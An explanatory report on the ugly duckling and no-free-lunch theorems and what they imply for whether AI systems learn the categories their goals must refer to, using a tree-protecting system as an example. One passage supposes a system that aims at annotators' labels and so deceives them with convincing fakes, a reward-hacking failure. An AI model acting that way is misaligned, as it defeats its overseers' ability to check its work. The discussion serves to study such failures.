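# No-free-lunch theorems, world structure and the concepts AI systems learn

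## Learned categories and what it means to aim values at them

Satosi Watanabe derived the ugly duckling theorem in 1969, showing that any two distinct things are equally alike if every possible property counts equally. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning from examples beats guessing on unseen cases when results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the world. Both results matter for AI because designers want to give systems goals that involve things such as trees, patients, fraud and harm. A system can pursue such a goal only if it groups the world in roughly the way its designers do, and the theorems seem to imply that nothing guarantees this.

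### One example: a system that protects trees

Suppose a team wants a system to protect trees but can't write a definition of a tree that covers every case. So they label photographs "tree" or "not tree", train the system to reproduce the labels, and then give it the goal of keeping as many trees standing as possible.

A *category*, or concept, is a way of grouping things that a system uses to make predictions. Its *extension* is the set of things in the group. Zack M. Davis's essay *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) gives the example of ancient sailors who wanted a word for the finned creatures they saw in the sea. That word's extension included salmon, guppies, sharks and dolphins, even though a modern biologist might group them differently. The extension the team has in mind for "tree" includes oaks, pines and bare larches in winter, and excludes telegraph poles. The team may have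 no settled view about palms and bonsai until somebody asks.

The photographs alone do not determine the extension. If ten kinds of object never appear in them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to mark those ten as "tree" or "not tree". All of them fit the photographs, and exactly half count any given one of the ten, such as the bonsai, as a tree. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form of this count. The trained system will nevertheless treat the bonsai one way or the other. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. In a neural network, the bias comes from such things as the architecture and the training procedure, and usually nobody has written it down.

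A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Membership in a category is often a latent variable. For example, a camera records colours and outlines but not whether an object is a tree. A system can introduce a variable for whether the object is a tree, infer its value from the outline, and use it to predict things the camera has not shown, such as that the object has roots underground, is wood inside, and will be in the same place tomorrow.

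A system's *ontology* is the whole set of variables and categories it uses to represent the world. One ontology might contain atoms and forces, and another tables, people and trees. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an agent, like a human, can have more than one. For example, a forester can think of a trunk as timber and later as a column under load.

### What a specification needs

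*Value specification* here means any way of telling an AI system what to pursue, whether through a written goal, a reward function (a rule that scores the system's behaviour), labelled examples, or people's feedback on what the system does. It works as intended only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the system must have the category the designers have in mind, the category must extend to new cases as the designers intended, and the system's goal must refer to that category and not a similar one.

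A system can predict what trees do without having a category of trees that a goal could refer to. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, imagines a physical model that simulates a forest molecule by molecule. The model contains all the information about the trees, but no part that one could pick out and plug into a goal. Someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as trees. Wentworth uses trees as a simpler stand-in for human values, his main subject. He argues that the difficulty is in pointing to those values within a model, since a good enough predictor will contain them anyway. He also notes that real networks trained to predict often do represent "tree" simply, as one neuron or one direction in the space of a few neurons' activity.

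A system can learn a usable category that covers the wrong things. Suppose a team trains a system to protect trees, using only photographs taken in parks in July. The system may learn something like "leafy mass on a trunk" instead of "tree", and test photographs from the same parks will not reveal the difference. It would then let a logging crew into a bare beech wood in January and protect a plastic ficus in a hotel lobby.

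*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) formalizes this gap. It models what the designers want as a family of proxies. Each proxy consists of a loss function (a measure of error), a source of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. The question is how many proxies a learner must see before it does well on the rest of the family. Any guarantee depends on assumptions that connect the proxies the learner has seen to those it hasn't, and those assumptions can't come from the seen proxies themselves.

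Even if a system's category of tree is flawless, its goal may refer to something else. People labeled the training photographs, so "what an annotator would mark as a tree" fits the labels at least as well as "tree" does, and better wherever an annotator made a mistake. A system with that goal could do very well by showing annotators convincing fakes. In 2020 Wentworth put about 70% on predictive systems ending up with a simple internal representation of human values. Given that they do, he put only 10–20% on feedback training producing a system that pursues those values. These are one researcher's rough guesses, made well before current systems existed, but they illustrate how a system could be likely to learn a category and still unlikely to aim at it.

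*Targeting* a category means making a system's goal refer to that one category, including in cases outside the training data. Even successful targeting can later fail if the system's concepts change. Del Rivo uses the term "ontological shift" for when an agent starts or stops believing in an entire class of entities. For example, hundreds of trunks in an aspen grove may grow from a single root system. An AI system that reorganised its picture of the forest around organisms might stop treating each trunk as a thing that can live or die, and it is unclear what "keep as many trees standing as possible" would then mean. Del Rivo is unsure how much of a problem such shifts will be in practice.

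### The argument

The worry that people draw from the theorems can be put in four steps:

1. Without a bias, no category is privileged over any other.
2. A learner's categories therefore come from its bias together with its data.
3. A specification can hit only a category that the learner has.
4. So whether a specification succeeds depends on something that the specification does not supply.

The argument uses the theorems in step 1, but step 3 depends on a different idea. Del Rivo illustrates it with the standard toy example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. If the machine's goal is a function of how many paperclips exist, its model of the world has to include paperclips.

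One objection to step 3 is that labelled examples are both a specification and training data, so a specification can help to create the category it needs. This seems right, and the team's photographs may well be the reason the system has any category of tree at all. But the photographs don't settle whether the ten unphotographed objects count as trees, so the objection only weakens the conclusion to "depends partly on something the specification does not supply".

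The conclusion is milder than it sounds. Nobody thinks letters are hopeless because they depend on the recipient's ability to read, which they do not supply. The four steps don't establish whether what is missing can be relied on, which is what matters, and much confusion comes from reading them as if they did.

### Three claims that get run together

The confusion is easier to see with three claims laid side by side:

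- Every learner needs some bias.
- A bias succeeds only if it matches the world.
- The world determines which categories a successful learner has.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that every learner needs some bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification, but they accept that any procedure working from data alone must have a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed rule for answering questions, and the rules are a uniform sample of all possible rules. The creatures face one question a day, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days every survivor has a perfect record, but if the fourth day's question is new, the survivors do no better than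 chance, because selection has only removed rules that gave wrong answers to the earlier questions.

An example in the same paper illustrates the claim about matching. It uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, because the function x ↦ x fits these observations. But x ↦ x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them, and it sends 0 to 9. A learner that considers only straight lines will do well if the first function is the true one, while a learner that considers only a certain family of cubics, no larger than the family of lines, will do well if the second is. The three observations do not favour either learner, and people's strong preference for the line is a bias of their own.

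Designers do not have to know the world's structure beforehand and build it in. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of shallow neural networks, shows that for certain structured problems the network can discover the relevant structure from the training data, though this requires some additional data. The paper calls such problems "inexpensive lunches". The network's architecture and training method still limit which kinds of structure it can find, so the network still has a bias, but a more general one.

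Most of the dispute is over the last claim, that the world determines the categories. This does not follow from the other two, because a successful learner has to fit the world, but there may be one way of fitting it or several. A botanist who groups plants by ancestry will put an oak with a strawberry before putting it with a pine, and can make good predictions about genes. A forester who groups them by size and form will put the oak with the pine, and can make good predictions about timber. Similarly, Davis observes that someone who knows only that the sailors' dolphins are water-dwellers can correctly predict fins and a streamlined body, but would be wrong to infer from the habits of fish that dolphins lay eggs.

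If the world determines which categories a system learns, then the world, which the team with the photographs shares with the system, supplies what their specification leaves out. Any system good enough to be useful will then probably have the category they want. If the world does not determine the categories, a system could predict very well and still have no category for trees as the team understands them. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues against the view that well-optimised systems all come to share representations. According to the paper, that view presupposes a single best way of representing the world and implies that any difference between two systems is just noise. The alternative is partial overlap, where some systems share some representations.

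The answer may also vary from one category to another. Del Rivo thinks that once a system has robustly learned an everyday perceptual category such as "tree" or "dog", further progress is unlikely to replace it with something alien, but that alien replacements for the concepts of theoretical physics and mathematics are very likely. If so, trees are an easy case, and success with them would be weak evidence about goals that involve less visible things.

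### The 2019 exchange and the positions since

The question came up in nearly this form in 2019, in the comments under Davis's essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The essay is about words and makes no claim about AI goals. It argues that a category can be wrong, meaning that it captures no statistical structure in reality. A commenter, dadadarren, asked whether Davis was in effect arguing against the ugly duckling theorem. Davis replied that he tried not to argue against theorems, as opposed to arguing that their premises don't apply, but he supposed that in spirit he was. He thought the answer would involve inductive bias and the "coincidence" that we live in a "low-entropy universe", one regular enough to give some ways of thinking a real advantage. He added that he did not understand the matter well enough to explain it, and mentioned as one obstacle that there is no canonical programming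 language in which to measure how simple something is. He also said that his essay made a narrower point, which did not depend on settling the larger question.

Davis holds that an agent's interests determine which variables it attends to, and that the world's statistics then fix the categories. Wentworth goes further with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of learners in the same world arrive at largely the same high-level concepts, so that the world in effect determines the variables too. A third view, opposed to both, holds that reality underdetermines concepts, and that which ones a learner forms depends in large part on its needs and construction.

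Others look for a general bias that could favour some categories over others. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) points to weighting properties so that those with short descriptions dominate. Ebtekar and colleagues also favour short programs, but they respond to the lack of a canonical language by measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask only that a learning algorithm do as well as possible relative to whatever model its user has chosen, and they leave the user to defend that choice.

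## The ugly duckling theorem

The claim that no category is privileged without a bias rests on a counting argument. In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), Watanabe measured the similarity of two things by how many properties they share, counting every possible property. By this measure, the ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, so the theorem is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

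### Two proofs

If every subset of n things counts as a category, there are 2ⁿ categories, because each thing can be in or out. For any two different things a and b, 2ⁿ⁻² subsets contain both, since each of the other n − 2 things can still be in or out. The same number contain neither, the same number contain only a, and the same number contain only b. So a and b are both in or both out of 2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets, which is exactly half of them, whichever two things they are.

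The ten kinds of object missing from the tree team's photographs can be labelled as trees or non-trees in 1,024 ways. A bonsai and a palm get the same label in 512 of these, and both count as trees in 256. If a lamp post is also among the ten, the same two figures apply to a bonsai and a lamp post.

Another proof starts from features, which is closer to how a computer stores data. Suppose k yes/no features describe each thing, so its description is one of 2ᵏ possible strings of k answers. A *Boolean function* gives a yes or a no for each string, which defines a new feature, such as "white but not first". Since it can answer either way for each string, there are 2^(2ᵏ) Boolean functions, or 16 for two features, 256 for three, and over four billion for five.

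Two different strings, x and y, must differ on at least one feature, i. Each function f can be paired with a function g that gives the same answer as f when feature i is "no" and the opposite answer when it is "yes". The partner of g is f again, so this sorts all the functions into pairs. Exactly one of x and y has "yes" for feature i, so f and g give opposite answers for that string and the same answer for the other. If f gives x and y the same answer, g gives them different answers, and vice versa. Therefore x and y get the same answer from exactly one function in every pair, or half of all the functions.

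This affects comparisons of such strings by *Hamming distance*, the number of features on which they differ. On the original k features, one string may be farther from the others than they are from each other. But if we add every feature computable from those k, any two different strings are the same distance apart.

### Three ducks

Watanabe's example has three ducks. Duck A is white and comes first, duck B is white but not first, and duck C is neither. On the two named features, A and B match on "white", B and C match on "first", and A and C match on neither, so A and C are the least alike.

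There are 16 Boolean functions of "white" and "first". But no duck here is first without being white, so functions that differ only on that combination pick out the same ducks. This leaves eight distinct predicates (descriptions that are true or false of each duck), one for every subset of the three:

| Predicate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | yes | yes | no |
| not white | no | no | yes |
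| first | yes | no | no |
| not first | no | yes | yes |
| white but not first | no | yes | no |
| first or not white | yes | no | yes |
| white or not white | yes | yes | yes |
| white and not white | no | no | no |

A and B agree on the first two rows and the last two. B and C agree on the two rows about being first and on the last two. A and C, which seemed to have nothing in common, agree on "white but not first" (false of both), "first or not white" (true of both), and the last two rows. Every pair agrees on four of the eight predicates.

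A ranking returns once some predicates count for more than others. If "white" and "first" count three points each and the other six count one point each, A and B score 6, B and C score 6, and A and C score 4, which is the original order. But if "first or not white" counts three points and every other predicate counts one, A and C score 6 and the other pairs score 4, so the two ducks that looked least alike are now the most alike.

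Which predicates look simple depends on which ones a language starts with, and the count gives them all equal weight. "First or not white" seems contrived because we build it from two other predicates, but a language could have a single word for it. Its speakers could then define "first" as meaning that both "white" and that word apply. In this little world, the definition picks out duck A and nothing else, just as "first" does.

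### Kindred arguments

Watanabe himself concluded, and repeated in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), that "any objects, in so far as they are distinguishable, are equally similar". They must be distinguishable because two things with exactly the same features agree on every predicate, not half. The paper also offers a general theorem covering both the ugly duckling theorem and "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction.

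Goodman made the same count in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). If the universe held only three things, any two of them would belong together to exactly two classes, namely the class of those two and the class of all three. In a larger universe the number is higher, but it is still the same for every pair. Goodman added that a statement of similarity is incomplete until someone specifies how the things are similar, and then becomes redundant, because calling two suitcases "similar in being red" just means that both are red.

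The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin gave a more everyday example in 1985, using plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kg, and less than 10,001 kg. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and both take up space. One could extend this list forever, and list just as many differences. Quine (1969) had made a similar point using set theory, where any two things both belong to any number of sets.

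The plum argument proves less than Watanabe's theorem. It shows that counting shared properties gives no useful answer when the list is endless, whereas Watanabe showed that even a finite, complete count is the same for every pair of objects.

### Infinitely many properties

Hardly anyone accepts that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson (2022) separates the argument into three premises to show which claims one could deny. The premises are that any two distinguishable things satisfy as many predicates in common as any other two, that every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and that degree of resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. If resemblance is the number of shared properties divided by the number that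 at least one of the two things has, it always equals one third. The two white ducks, for example, share two of the six properties that at least one of them has.

Since most discussions, like the one about plums, involve infinitely many properties, one might suspect that infinity causes the trouble. Extending the theorem to infinitely many predicates does require two extra assumptions. The first is that any collection of predicates, however large, has a possible predicate that means "at least one of these" and another that means "all of these". The second is that "and" distributes over infinitely many alternatives as it does over two. A critic might reject the first assumption because nobody can utter an infinitely long sentence. Blumson answers that a short predicate can cover infinitely many others, as "is prime" covers "is two", "is three", "is five" and so on.

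More importantly, the finite case needs neither assumption. A die can land in six ways, so there are 2⁶ = 64 predicates about how it lands, and the theorem applies to them. A digital camera with finitely many pixels and brightness levels can produce only finitely many pictures, so the theorem applies to those pictures too. Having infinitely many predicates would, if anything, make similarity harder to measure, because the fraction of shared properties would be infinity over infinity, which is undefined.

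### Fewer properties

A more popular response is that most predicates don't correspond to real properties. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished *abundant* properties, one for every possible predicate, from *sparse* ones, a small set that accounts for how things really resemble each other. Physics provides the obvious candidates, such as mass, charge and spin. But ravens and magpies don't resemble each other in charge or spin, so a theory of everyday resemblance has to add larger-scale properties and a way of choosing them.

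Blumson tries several rules for deciding which predicates count as properties and finds that each admits too many or too few. One rule admits only predicates that something actually satisfies. This excludes "faster than light", but no two existing things shared that property anyway, so every pair still scores one third. Another rule admits only the most specific predicates, those that no narrower predicate can refine. Each duck then has exactly one property (such as "white and first"), different ducks share none, and every pair scores zero.

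Any two different things also score zero on David Armstrong's influential theory, even though it seems to avoid both extremes. The theory rejects negative properties and "or" properties, but accepts an "and" property whenever something has both parts. Suppose "red" and "square" are two properties of a red square tile. Then "red and square" is a property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or else red and square", which is an "or" of two properties, and the theory rejects those. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for "red" and "red and square" to be the same property. The same reasoning applies to "square", so the tile has just one property, which is why different things score zero. Blumson takes this proof from John Bacon, who published it in 1986.

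A sparse theory can still work, as the list "white, first" does for the ducks, and Blumson doesn't claim otherwise. The failures suggest that a rule about "and", "or" and "not" is a poor way to find such a list, as one would expect, since the count treats "first" and "first or not white" alike. Someone who produces a good list has used other information. Blumson also points out that a short list amounts to a set of weights, with 1 for each property on the list and 0 for everything else. So this response is still a form of weighting, though it may be a good one.

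### Resemblance without counting

One can also deny that resemblance has anything to do with counting properties. According to resemblance nominalism, which *Class Nominalism and Resemblance Nominalism* describes, two apples are red because they resemble each other, not the other way round. The theorem doesn't refute this view, but the view assumes that some pairs resemble each other more than others, and it doesn't help a learner that needs to compute which pairs those are.

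Psychologists have often treated dissimilarity as distance, with each thing as a point in a space. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that human judgements behave like distances. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, although a distance is the same in both directions. Jamaica is like Cuba (they are neighbours), and Cuba was like Russia (they were political allies), but Jamaica is nothing like Russia. Even where distances describe the judgements well, somebody has to choose the axes and how far to stretch each one, which is again a choice of weights. Goodman's example is musical pitch, which seems to have only one axis. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, but it is not obviously more similar to the D.

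Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, object to treating similarity as a calculation over a ready-made list of properties. Suppose one man wears a black-and-white striped shirt with red-and-green checked trousers, and another wears a black-and-white checked shirt with red-and-green striped trousers. If you match shirt with shirt, the colours agree but the patterns don't, and if you match stripes with stripes, it's the reverse. A person comparing the two men has to decide what corresponds to what before counting any matches. This seems right, and it means that a realistic account of similarity has to specify these correspondences as well as the weight of each property, so similarity depends even more on something beyond the bare properties.

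### Unequal weights

This leaves the response that worked for the ducks, which is to let some properties count for more. Tversky's "contrast model" is the classic version. It gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

Here A and B are the sets of features that belong to a and b. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β weight the features that a and b share, those only a has and those only b has. The theorem is a special case. If the features are all the subsets of n things and f counts them, f equals 2ⁿ⁻² in each of the three terms, so S is the same for every pair. Pairs can therefore differ in similarity only because of f or the choice of features, and Tversky acknowledged that people extract a short list of relevant features before comparing things.

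Goodman anticipated this move too, and replied that importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The colourless two seem more alike, but one holds hydrochloric acid, the other holds water, and the red one holds water with vegetable dye. To a thirsty person who knows this, the two glasses of water are more alike.

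Experiments support his claim that similarity shifts. In one of Tversky's studies, which Medin and colleagues review, participants chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. People seem to have grouped the countries by political system when Poland was an option and by location when Norway was.

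But the weights shift predictably. A separate group had sorted the same countries into pairs, and their sortings predicted which way the choices would move. Medin and colleagues describe other, equally orderly shifts. Beginners classify physics problems by surface features, while experts classify them by the underlying principle. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and release it later. Medin and colleagues conclude that the process of comparison constrains which respects count, so psychologists can keep using similarity as an explanation if they study that process.

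People agree fairly well when they rate similarity. Medin and colleagues imagine a sceptic who replies that there is a "hidden contract": experimenters and participants find the same features natural, so similarity looks more stable than it is. For someone who wants a machine to share human categories, the orderly shifts are evidence that human weightings have a structure it could learn, but not that a machine built differently from people would arrive at those weightings by itself.

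In the 1960s and 1970s, numerical taxonomists tried to do without a chosen weighting. They hoped to get theory-free classifications by running algorithms on plain measurements of organisms. According to the essay *Similarity* (2010), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the methods produced far too many classifications. The groups changed with the components compared and with the cut-off for membership, which bacteriologists tended to set at 70% similarity and other biologists at 90%, 95% or even 99%. The techniques remained useful in molecular genetics, where researchers have something definite to compare, such as two gene sequences.

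Blumson thinks logic can at least narrow down the weights. He proposes that each property has a degree of "peculiarity" between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 minus that degree. A property that applies to everything has peculiarity 1, so its weight is 0. For two properties that exclude each other, the peculiarity of "one or the other" must be at least the sum of their separate peculiarities. It follows that "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red", and "red or square" weighs at most as much as "red". Because the combined peculiarity can exceed the sum, "red or orange" can be a more natural grouping than "yellow or purple", even if all four colours are equally natural.

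These rules are sensible but leave almost everything open. Suppose each predicate true of just one duck has a peculiarity of 0, "white" has 0.2, and "not first" and "first or not white" have 0.8 each. The two white ducks are then the most alike. If the figures for "white" and "first or not white" are swapped, ducks A and C are the most alike instead, and every rule is still satisfied. Blumson leaves open whether the weights reflect what matters to someone, as Goodman thought, or an objective naturalness, as Lewis did. He admits that infinite cases remain awkward. A 2 kg object shares infinitely many properties of the form "between 1 kg and so many kg" with a 3 kg object, and if each property has a substantial weight, the total is infinite.

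### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that similarity needs a weighting. It doesn't prove that all weightings are equally good, though people sometimes read it that way. Counting every predicate equally is one choice of weights, and the proofs give no reason to prefer it. The proofs also use no information about how ducks behave, which berries are poisonous, or whether a trunk will still be standing tomorrow, so they can't show that two weightings are equally useful for predicting such things.

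Medin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Someone who wonders whether an unfamiliar snake is dangerous could ask whether it looks more like a rattlesnake or a garter snake, or could note that "snake" rhymes with "lake". Both are ways of comparing things, but only the first helps in judging the danger. The theorem doesn't explain whether people get the better weighting from evolution, from experience or from other people. It also doesn't settle whether a weighting that has worked on every snake so far will work on the next one, which is a question about learning.

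## The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning

*Supervised learning* means predicting the labels of new cases from labelled examples, as the tree team's system does with photographs. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proves that a learner's good performance in some situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves closely related results and concludes that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, including some that nobody would use.

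### Three mornings of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the result with an example. On each of three mornings you get a bowl of oatmeal, and before eating it you predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learning algorithm is a rule that gives a prediction for every possible record of earlier bowls: the empty record on day one, T or N on day two, and TT, TN, NT or NN on day three. There are seven records with two possible predictions each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

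Each of the 128 algorithms makes no errors in exactly one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. This is because each of the eight patterns of right and wrong predictions comes from exactly one history. The algorithm's day-one prediction is fixed, so only one day-one outcome fits a given pattern. That outcome determines the record, which determines the day-two prediction, so again only one outcome fits, and the same is true on day three. The average error rate is therefore (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2.

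For example, the rule "start with T, then predict whatever happened yesterday" is always right in the history TTT and always wrong in NTN. The rule "start with T, then predict the opposite of yesterday" is always right in TNT and always wrong in NNN. A third rule predicts T every day regardless of the evidence, and it does as well on average as the other two.

The second example is closer to the tree team's problem. Now you can check whether a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them as tasty or not. Suppose you have tasted six kinds and none was tasty. Four labellings fit these results, because each of the other two kinds could be tasty or not. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two kinds, it gets both right under one of the four labellings, one right under two, and neither right under the last. So its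 average error on them is again 1/2, even if it makes the natural guess that neither is tasty.

### Counting only unseen cases

The score in the second example leaves out the six kinds of bowl you have already tasted. Wolpert calls this *off-training-set error*. Most learning theory instead uses the error over all cases, seen and unseen. If the eight kinds are equally common, a learner that memorises six labels and guesses the other two has an average error of 1/2 by Wolpert's measure and 1/8 by the usual one. Wolpert prefers his measure because nobody wants to know how well a learner reproduces its training data.

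This choice usually makes little difference to the theorems. Forty yes/no features can describe over a trillion kinds of bowl. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that if all kinds are equally common and the learner sees fewer than a million examples, the two measures differ by at most about one part in a million, on average over training samples. They add that the two are often close in realistic problems where some kinds are much more common than others.

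The full theorem also allows for luck in the labels, so that the same kind of bowl can be tasty one day and not the next. Each kind x has its own probability pₓ of being tasty. The uniform prior treats every value of pₓ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, independently for each x. For every learning algorithm A and every sample too small to include all the kinds,

average off-training-set error of A = 1/2,

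where the average covers the values of pₓ, the training samples and the test cases. This holds however common or rare each kind of bowl is.

The result assumes that an answer is simply right or wrong. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), covers other ways of scoring, for which the result can fail. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between the answer and the label. Under the uniform prior, a learner that always answers 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 each time, while a learner that answers 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 1/2. The first learner does better because it hedges, not because it has learned anything about unseen cases.

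### Why the result holds

In the simpler case without luck, N possible instances have 2ᴺ labellings, and the uniform prior gives each labelling a probability of 1/2ᴺ. Labelling each instance by tossing a fair coin produces the same probabilities. The labels are therefore independent under this prior, and seeing some of them gives no information about the rest, just as six heads in a row from a fair coin give no information about the seventh toss.

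*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the result by pairing each situation in which a classifier does well with an "inverse" in which it does badly. The inverse flips the labels of all the unseen instances and leaves the training data unchanged. The learner therefore gives the same answers, but its right answers on unseen instances become wrong and vice versa. Its error rate on those instances changes from e to 1 − e, so the average over the two situations is 1/2.

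The uniform prior implies very strange beliefs about trees. If two photographs of an oak, taken a second apart, differ by even one pixel, they are different instances. Someone who held this prior and had seen a million photographs of that oak labelled "tree" would therefore still give even odds that a new one would have the same label. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepts Schaffer's law but argues that its way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

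### The link to the ugly duckling theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention Watanabe's theorem as a precursor of the example with eight kinds of bowl, but don't explain the connection. The derivation below is original to this report.

Define the similarity of two things a and b as the probability that a randomly drawn labelling f treats them alike:

s(a, b) = P(f(a) = f(b)).

Under the uniform prior, this is the fraction of all labellings on which a and b agree. The counting argument behind the ugly duckling theorem shows that this fraction is 1/2 for every pair.

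The same definition covers unequal weights. In one of the duck examples, "white" and "first" counted three points each and the other six predicates one point each. Dividing each weight by the total of 12 turns the weights into probabilities. The two white ducks then have a similarity of 6/12, and ducks A and C 4/12. If the world produced labellings with these probabilities, a learner that had seen A's label could guess the opposite for C and be right two times in three. So choosing weights for properties is equivalent to choosing a prior over labellings.

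But the no-free-lunch result requires more than equal similarity. Suppose that the number of tasty mornings out of three is always even, and that the four histories satisfying this (NNN, TTN, TNT and NTT) are equally likely. Any two mornings match in exactly two of the four histories, so every pair has a similarity of 1/2, as in the ugly duckling theorem. Yet anyone who knows the first two outcomes can predict the third with certainty. To rule out every possible learner, the labels must be jointly independent, not just pairwise independent. The uniform prior guarantees this, and it also makes every pair equally similar.

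A similarity measure does not always show how well a learner will do, because a world can have no useful pairwise similarities and still be easy to predict.

### Performance as overlap

What happens under other priors? Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers this question more important than the uniform case. His formula gives the probability of each possible level of error. Taking the average gives

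E(C | d) = Σ_f Σ_h P(h | d) · P(f | d) · C(f, h, d).

Here d is the training data, f is a possible true labelling, and h is a labelling the learner might choose. C(f, h, d) is the off-training-set error of h if f is the truth. P(h | d) is the probability that the learner chooses h given the data, and P(f | d) is the probability that f is the true labelling given the data. The first describes only the learner and the second only the world. As long as the scoring treats f and h symmetrically, expected error depends on how well these two distributions overlap.

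For example, suppose the world is regular enough that, after six kinds of oatmeal have been bad, the last two are both bad with probability 0.7, and each of the other three possibilities has probability 0.1.

| True labels of the last two kinds | Probability | Error of a learner that predicts N, N | Error of a learner that predicts T, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| N, T | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
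| T, N | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T, T | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The first learner has an expected error of 0.2 and the second 0.8. If all four rows had probability 1/4, both errors would be 0.5. So a learner that reliably beats chance on new cases must have a bias that matches the world. Wolpert's example of such a match comes from work on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. He presumes that researchers, over many thousands of person-years, have fitted their algorithms to the instances they care about, without anyone stating a probability distribution over those instances.

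To beat chance on unseen cases, a learner must exploit a regularity in the prior, and a non-uniform prior may not have one that helps. Suppose cold oatmeal is never tasty, but each kind of hot oatmeal has an independent 50% chance of being tasty. This prior is far from uniform, but once the training data include every cold kind, no learner can beat chance on the remaining kinds. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also warns against assuming that every non-uniform distribution offers a free lunch. Wolpert similarly points out that showing the real world to be non-uniform doesn't by itself establish which algorithm to use.

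The formula constrains a learner's predictions but not its internal categories, because the only part of the learner it includes is h, the labels the learner gives. A system that stores a table of eight answers and one that works out whether the oats are burnt can have the same error in every possible world. We therefore can't infer from high accuracy whether a system has a category that a goal could refer to. Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule model of a forest is an example. For the same reason, the theorems can't show that a successful system's categories must be alien.

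### Are all algorithms equivalent?

Wolpert applied the theorem to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user holds back part of the data, tests each candidate on it, and keeps the one that does best. *Anti-cross-validation* follows the same procedure but keeps the one that does worst. Each is a rule that turns data into predictions, so the theorem covers both, and Wolpert concluded in 1996 that neither is better a priori. He meant that preferring one to the other can't be justified without assumptions about the world, and he made clear that he was not calling them equally good in practice.

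In the same paper, he defended the uniform prior as the average case. Averaging over all possible priors with equal weight gives the uniform prior again, so for every prior that favours one algorithm there is another that favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that treating all priors equally is itself a choice, open to the original objection. They also ask what the probability of a learning situation could mean. If it is somebody's degree of belief, that person needs a reason for it. If it is a physical chance, as Wolpert seems to intend, he needs to explain what process generates learning situations and why their distribution should be uniform.

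Instead of treating all eight oatmeal histories as equally likely, a learner could treat every *number* of tasty mornings, from zero to three, as equally likely, and split each number's probability evenly among the histories with that number. TTT then has probability 1/4 and TTN has 1/12, so after two tasty mornings the third is tasty with probability 3/4. The learner can now extrapolate, which is impossible when all histories are equally likely. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, makes a stronger point about infinite sequences. The uniform prior over them gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program can produce, so a person who holds it is certain from the start that the world is irregular.

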